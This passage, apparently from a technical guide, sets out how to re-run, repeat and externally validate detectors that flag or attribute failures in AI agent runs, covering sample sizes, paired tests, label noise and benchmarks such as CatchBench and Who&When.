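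| Exercise | What stays the same | What is new | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Code, traces and labels | The person running it and, if needed, fresh model outputs | The release is incomplete or wrong, or the score came from one lucky set of outputs |
| Repeat study | Method, agent and kind of task | Traces and labels | The first score depended on its particular traces |
| External validation | Detector and threshold | Agent, tasks or environment, and labellers | The detector fails on that source, or its labels define failure differently |

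### How to carry out each exercise

Someone replicating a detector's result starts with the released traces, labels, predictions and code. They check the number of traces against the paper, recompute the score from the saved predictions, and then generate new predictions, because recomputing the score tests only the scoring. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, has a separate category for attempts that only repeat a number shipped with the code.

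A replication can also match the reported total without testing the original finding. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced a reported metric almost exactly, but on a different subset of the data, so the finding remained unchecked. For a detector, comparing the replicated and original answers trace by trace would expose such a mismatch.

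Re-runs can agree with each other and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's environment in 24 states, restored five copies of each, and continued the copies with a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so a check of outcomes alone would have missed the fault. Benchmark builders who use replay to label the decisive step should therefore compare a restored run with the original before trusting the labels.

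A repeat study needs new tasks chosen by the same rule, runs by the same agent, and labels made under the same definition. To test the detector itself, the researcher can run the frozen version on the new runs. To test the method, the researcher can build a new detector by the published procedure. A lower score in either test may be due to chance. If recall was 48 out of 60 in the first study and 42 out of 60 in the second, the drop of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points.

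External validation tests a detector on traces from a new source, and a poor result is easier to interpret if only one thing has changed. *RecordRoute* (2026), which presents an attribution method, reports accuracy on new task benchmarks and new agent frameworks in separate tables. If a detector fails but its AUROC is still high, recalibration could help. Relabelling a small sample of the new traces under the detector builders' definition of failure shows whether the labels are the problem.

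### What re-runs of attribution methods have found

Naagarajan and Streif ran Who&When's released code with its original prompts and answer parser. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, whereas the best published results came from GPT-4o. When the judge read each generated run in one go, it found the labelled step in 19 of 126 runs (15.1%). Always naming the first step finds it in 20 (15.9%). The re-run therefore does not show that the method is worse than this rule, but it gives no sign that the method is better. The published accuracy is 12.5%, but the similar score is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it looks because the judge was a different model.

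The benchmark's step-by-step method, in which the judge checks one step at a time, scored 4.0% in the same re-run, compared with about 25% in the original paper. The parser records an error only if the reply opens with a fixed phrase, and the small model often answered in another format. Naagarajan and Streif rightly draw no conclusion about the method from this score. But the parser is part of the detector, so a user who changes the judge model may have to change the parser too.

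Other teams have re-run the same methods while testing their own.

| Method and runs | Published step accuracy | Step accuracy in re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole trace at once, generated runs | 12.5% | 15.1% (Qwen2.5-7B), 15.9% (GPT-4o) |
| Who&When, step by step, generated runs | About 25% | 4.0% (Qwen2.5-7B), 20.1% (GPT-4o) |
| CORRECT, generated runs | 38.1% | 15.3% (GPT-4o), 29.1% (Qwen3.5-9B) |
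| CHIEF, hand-built runs | 29.3% | 14.9% (GPT-4o), 17.0% (DeepSeek V3.2), 3.4% (Qwen3.5-9B) |

The GPT-4o figures in the first two rows come from *StepFinder* (2026) and appear to cover three passes over all 126 generated runs. GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across passes, so the original 25% is about two standard deviations above the re-run's average. Either a lucky pass or a later version of GPT-4o could explain the difference.

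The gap for CHIEF is wider. On hand-built runs, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong* reports 14.9% with GPT-4o, testing on half the runs and withholding the task's correct answer. With 29 hand-built runs in the test half and three random seeds, that is 13 correct answers out of 87. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report 17.0% with DeepSeek V3.2 in *FALAT*. Two teams using different models got little more than half the published score. Differences in model and settings may explain the gap, but a new user should expect a score closer to 15% than to 29%. On generated runs, CHIEF scored from 17.5% to 37.3% across the two papers, depending mainly on the judge model, so a CHIEF score means little unless the judge is named.

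Both CHIEF re-runs come from teams that propose a competing method and so have less reason to get the best performance from CHIEF. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong* chose its own method's settings on labelled validation runs, but ran the trained baselines with the settings their papers recommend. The original developers should be able to check the configuration before a re-run is published, but should have no control over the result.

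*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a baseline's published score if the baseline has no complete public code and that score is higher than the paper's own re-run. This is another way to avoid underrating baselines, but it hides failed re-runs from the reader. It also favours lucky scores, since the higher of two noisy measurements is too high on average. Reporting both scores avoids both problems.

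A comparison is even weaker if it uses another detector's published score without re-running that detector. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) compares its cross-validated accuracy on Who&When with AgenTracer's published accuracy. Its model was trained on Who&When runs, while AgenTracer was trained on more than 2,000 runs from other sources. The paper states that the comparison is not controlled.

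A failed re-run is least conclusive when the method was rebuilt from its description. Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt a specialist attribution system whose weights are unreleased, and it found 25.4% of the labelled steps in generated runs, well below the original's score. They had to guess the prompts and decoding settings, so the shortfall may come from those guesses. Such attempts also need careful checking. In *RECLAIM*, the most common fault in how the agents worked was reimplementing an experiment but never checking the result, which happened in 63 of 400 attempts.

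### A protocol for external validation

1. Freeze the detector. Save the code, prompts, parser, thresholds, software versions and the dated version of any judge model, and publish hashes of the files.
2. Write down the claim in one sentence that names the agents, tasks and kinds of failure it covers.
3. Register the primary metric, the baselines, the pass mark, the number of runs and the treatment of unreadable answers.
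4. Have people who did not build the detector choose the tasks, run the agents and keep every run, successes included.
5. Have two people label each run without seeing the detector's output, and settle their disagreements before anyone computes a score.
6. Run the frozen detector once, including any repeats that the plan specifies, and compute the registered metric.
7. Publish the result for every detector, prompt and version tested, together with the answer for each trace.
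8. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks, so that related runs stay together.

The pass mark should apply to the lower limit of the interval, not to the point estimate. A detector that catches 42 of 60 failures has a measured recall of 0.70, but its true recall could plausibly be 0.58. Requiring the lower limit to exceed 0.70 is a proper test of that threshold, but it requires a sample with more failures.

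Excluding a few unreadable answers can remove a much larger share of what a detector is supposed to find. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that audit agents, one task is to find the permissions that an agent has but doesn't need. The parser rejected a language-model judge's reply on only 5 of 1,187 agent configurations, but one of those five contains 337 of the 2,893 unneeded permissions. Zhao and colleagues compare the judge with a rule-based scanner only on the 1,182 configurations that both answered, so the comparison omits 0.4% of the configurations but at least 12% of the unneeded permissions. For a deployed detector, counting an unreadable answer as a missed alert is usually fairer, because the user receives no alert.

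Researchers can change a registered plan if they disclose the change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned to reproduce another team's six tables exactly, but two didn't match. They misdiagnosed the mismatch and relaxed the criterion to identical estimates with overlapping intervals. They had been using an unsupported version of the programming language, and with a supported version all six tables matched byte for byte. Because they published the amendment, readers can see that the exact test was the right one.

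For attribution, the registered baselines should include positional rules and also others, such as naming the longest step. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* reports that the longest-step rule is right on 18.2% of Who&When's generated runs and 19.0% of its hand-built ones. The hand-built figure is 11 of 58 runs, the same number Claude Sonnet 4 got right in the AgenTracer paper's tests.

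Reporting every detector lets a reader account for chance findings. Zhao and colleagues publish 138 comparisons with 95% intervals and no correction, so about seven intervals would exclude zero by chance if no method differed from its comparator. Naagarajan and Streif named three main tests in advance and applied a Holm correction, which compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

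Checklists from other fields cover much of this procedure. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for science that uses machine learning, has 32 questions, including some on leakage and how far the findings generalise. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the risk of bias in such models, with 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation. A paper can report every item in REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI and still describe a biased study, so a reviewer also needs something like PROBAST+AI.

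The clinical tools also cover whether the people who determined the outcome were blind to the information used for the prediction. Labellers of agent traces usually can't be fully blind, because they have to read the same trace as the detector. A developer can hide the detector's output from them or, better, check the outcome in the environment, as τ-bench does with its database. None of the three lists was written for agents, so a developer has to add items for the agent's version, tools, temperature and simulated user.

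### Retired judges, random outputs and uncertain labels

A prompted detector depends on a model that its developer may not control. The provider can update the model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Anyone with the saved predictions can then still check the published score, but nobody can run that detector on new traces. A successor model with the same prompt is a new detector, and its threshold and scores need a new test.

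The developer can prepare for a judge's retirement by running the old and new judges on the same traces while both are available, because the choice of judge can greatly affect the results. Zhao and colleagues gave eleven language models the same prompt and the same 126 Who&When runs, and they named the labelled step in 12.7% to 45.2% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested later in repeated runs, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. An open-weight judge avoids the problem of retirement because the developer can archive it.

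Random outputs call for repeated runs, but repeats are no substitute for more traces. Suppose a judge is always right on 70% of traces, always wrong on 10%, and right half the time on the other 20%, so its accuracy is 80%. For *n* traces with *r* repeats each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{r}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of a right answer on trace *i*. Here the two terms are 0.11 and 0.05/*r*. With 100 traces, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for a single run and 3.5 for five repeats. Using 200 traces once each brings it down to 2.8 at less than half the cost in judge calls. Treating the five repeats as 500 independent traces would give 1.8, which is far too small.

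If the product calls the judge once, the score should be the average over single calls. A majority vote of five calls is a different detector with five times the running cost, and picking the best of five introduces the selection bias described earlier.

A measure of agreement between labellers should correct for chance. If two labellers each mark 10% of runs as failed and agree on 92%, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's κ is then (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56, which is only moderate agreement.

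Even small error rates in the labels can distort a test when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, and labellers miss 5 of those failures and wrongly mark 19 of the 950 successes as failed, they report 64 failures. A perfect detector flags the 50 real failures, of which 45 are labelled correctly, so its measured recall is 45/64, or 0.70, and its measured precision is 0.90. It would fail a test that required recall of 0.80. A third labeller should therefore recheck the runs where the detector and the labels disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, because rechecking the disagreements alone can raise the detector's score but never lower it.

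The judge under test must not supply the labels. For part of the data in CatchBench's permission task, a permission counts as unneeded only if two language models both classify it as unneeded. Either model would have a recall of 1 on these labels because it has already flagged every permission that counts as unneeded, so Zhao and colleagues score a third model.

### How many runs a claim needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that it raises no alarm on *n* independent successful runs is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance has to be at most 5%, so

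$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

This gives 59 runs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. The number of runs is roughly 3/*p*. A good detector can easily fail this test, because one false alarm is enough. Allowing a few false alarms, with the number fixed in advance, takes more runs but makes a good detector more likely to pass.

| False alarms allowed | Successful runs needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 2% passes the 5% test | Successful runs needed for a 1% limit |
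|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 473 |
| 4 | 181 | 70% | 913 |

These numbers assume independent runs, so the simplest design uses one run from each of 59 different tasks. With three runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the required number of runs rises from 59 to 118. If the detector raised no false alarms, resampling tasks does not help, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. A cautious tester applies the formula to the number of tasks instead of the number of runs.

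Recall is measured on failed runs. If a detector's true recall is 0.80, a replication needs about 120 independent failures to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that recall exceeds 0.70. At a failure rate of 5%, collecting them takes about 2,400 runs. Choosing harder tasks gives more failures per run, but the measured recall then describes failures on those tasks.

Detecting small differences in AUROC also requires large samples. On tau-bench, the two best methods in *CatchBench* each have an AUROC of 0.665 on complete traces, just below the benchmark's 0.70 mark for a useful warning. The 660 runs are too few to tell whether either method's true AUROC is below the mark. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this would take about 410 independent groups of runs for one method and 434 for the other.

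The number of agents is a separate sample size. If a detector passes on all five agents tested, and those agents were drawn at random from the agents that customers use, the share of agents on which it would pass could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. To show that the share is above 80%, the detector would have to pass on all of 14 randomly drawn agents. These figures are optimistic because testers pick the agents they can get instead of drawing them at random.

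### Comparing two methods on the same traces

Two methods tested on the same traces get many of the same ones right or wrong, and a paired test uses this overlap. Suppose methods A and B each select a step in each of 120 failed runs.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 18 |
| A wrong | 6 | 36 |

A is right on 78 runs (65%) and B on 66 (55%), a difference of 10 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. On 96 runs they are both right or both wrong, so those runs don't favour either method. The exact McNemar test uses only the other 24, of which A is right on 18 and B on 6. If the methods were equally good, each of those 24 runs would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.023. An unpaired test, which treats the two accuracies as coming from different runs, gives 0.11.

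With the same accuracies but a split of 30 to 18, the paired test would also give about 0.11. Readers cannot work out the split from the two accuracies, so papers should publish the answer for each trace. If a task has several runs, the test should randomly swap the labels A and B for whole tasks at a time and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

The choice of test matters most when the methods rarely disagree. Only three of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs separate Naagarajan and Streif's text-based method from the last-step rule, and the text-based method was right on all three. The exact test gave 0.125 for this result. Resampling all 58 runs with replacement (a bootstrap) gives 0.044, which looks significant but mostly measures how often a resample leaves out all three runs. The methods tie only in those resamples, which have a probability of $(55/58)^{58}$,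 or about 0.046, and no resample can favour the rule. The exact test is therefore the better guide.

For detection, the same test can separately compare recall on failed runs and false alarms on successful runs. A method that catches more failures but raises more false alarms may only have a lower threshold.

### What CatchBench makes comparable

Zhao and colleagues built *CatchBench* so that methods can share data, labels and scoring code. Each method lists the tasks it supports and returns its metrics, and the software scores it alongside the others. The release has 72 methods on nine leaderboards, which cover an agent's configuration before a run, the growing trace during the run, and the finished trace afterward.

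Scores are comparable only within a leaderboard. An F1 of 0.695 for finding unneeded permissions and an accuracy of 45.2% for naming the faulty step are based on different labels, metrics and baselines, so they cannot show which task a model does better. Even within a leaderboard, it is often unclear which model is best. GPT-5.5 has the highest score for naming the faulty step, but the intervals for its leads over the next three models all include zero.

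The interface also cannot make an adapted method equivalent to the original. The entry for GUARDIAN, a published detector for groups of agents, leaves out two parts of its training objective, so its AUROC of 0.767 on the coding traces is a fair score for this version but not a replication of the published version. Some detectors' results depend on the random seed. GAAN, a graph-based method, has the highest score on those traces, 0.850, but that score comes from a single seed that did better than its average over twenty. Using four times as many seeds for DOMINANT, another graph-based method, changed its average by more than 0.10.

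A shared baseline can still be too weak. Failed coding runs in *CatchBench* tend to be shorter than successful ones. Adding information about how the steps depend on each other raised AUROC by 0.147 over a model that is linear in run length, but changed it by −0.005, with an interval that includes zero, over a model that fits a flexible curve to run length. Anyone who claims that a detector measures more than run length should test it against the flexible model.

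According to the CatchBench project page, re-running the permission leaderboard takes about a second offline and the full set about nine minutes. Neither requires calls to a language model because the release includes the judges' predictions. The software does not produce scores if a source dataset has changed. Two methods may differ by up to 0.005 because Windows and Linux machines round differently. Some software versions are not pinned, which could cause other differences later. The team's own library computes most of the entries, and the team's own method is one of the entries, though it only ties with the positional rule on Who&When.

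All this is enough for re-runs and paired comparisons. The agent traces come from public collections, so a new detector that scores well may have been tuned on them. External validation still needs traces from other sources.

### Whether full validation costs too much

Developers often change a detector's prompts and models, and an external validation may take months, so the tested version may be replaced before the validation ends. For attribution, the labelling alone would take about 55 hours for 120 failures, each labelled once, at the pace of Who&When's experts, who took 84 hours over 184 runs.

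The objection is a good reason not to demand full validation of every release, but it doesn't justify keeping the old claim. If the tested version is gone, its score no longer describes the product. A developer who can't test the detector on other agents can claim only that it works on the agent it was tested on. Fifty-nine successful runs with automatically checked outcomes are enough to support a modest claim about false alarms.

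The developer can also avoid much of this work if a new version behaves like the old one. Without any labels, the developer can run both versions on 500 saved traces and count the alerts that differ. If none differ, the developer can be 95% confident that the versions would disagree on less than 0.6% of similar runs. The old false-positive rate then carries over almost unchanged. Recall could change more, because if 5% of runs fail, a change in 0.6% of runs could affect up to 12% of the failures. The saved set should therefore include many known failures. If some alerts do differ, the developer needs to label only those runs to see which version is better.

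A narrower claim works only if readers notice its limits, so the limits belong in the same sentence as the score. A company that advertises "95% of failures caught" and mentions only in a footnote that it tested the detector on one benchmark has still claimed that the detector works beyond that benchmark.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test alone. Its example is a coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose problems came from a tutorial website. The best models are the ones that trained on that site, so the claim that they can code is false even though their scores are reproducible. Adding more problems from the same site would make the scores more precise, but the claim would still be false.

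Likewise, re-running the code of a detector that recognises one benchmark's agent or labelling rule will reproduce its score every time. The chapter also covers whether a score predicts an independent outcome that matters, which for the cancelled lamp order could be a complaint or a missing refund.

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each wording. Every performance claim also requires a frozen detector and a report of every version tested.

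| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "Anyone can recompute our score." | Public labels, predictions and scoring code, and one outsider who got the same number |
| "The detector scores X on this benchmark." | A re-run with fresh model outputs, repeated if they are random, beside simple baselines |
| "It detects failures in new runs by this agent." | New runs on unseen tasks, successes included, at the original threshold, with intervals clustered by task |
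| "It flags fewer than 5% of this agent's successful runs." | No false alarm in 59 independent successful runs, or a larger test fixed in advance; 299 for a 1% limit |
| "It works on other agents after calibration." | Tests on several agents, with separate runs for calibration and scoring, and the number of successes a user needs |
| "It works on other agents as shipped." | The original threshold on several agents chosen by outsiders, with recall and false alarms for each |
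| "It finds the step where a run went wrong." | Natural failures, a stated labelling rule, and a paired test against the best positional and longest-step rules |
| "It is better than detector B." | A paired test on the same traces, with the same information and similar tuning effort for both |
| "It catches failures in production." | Live runs at their natural failure rate, independently checked outcomes, and a random sample of runs without alerts |
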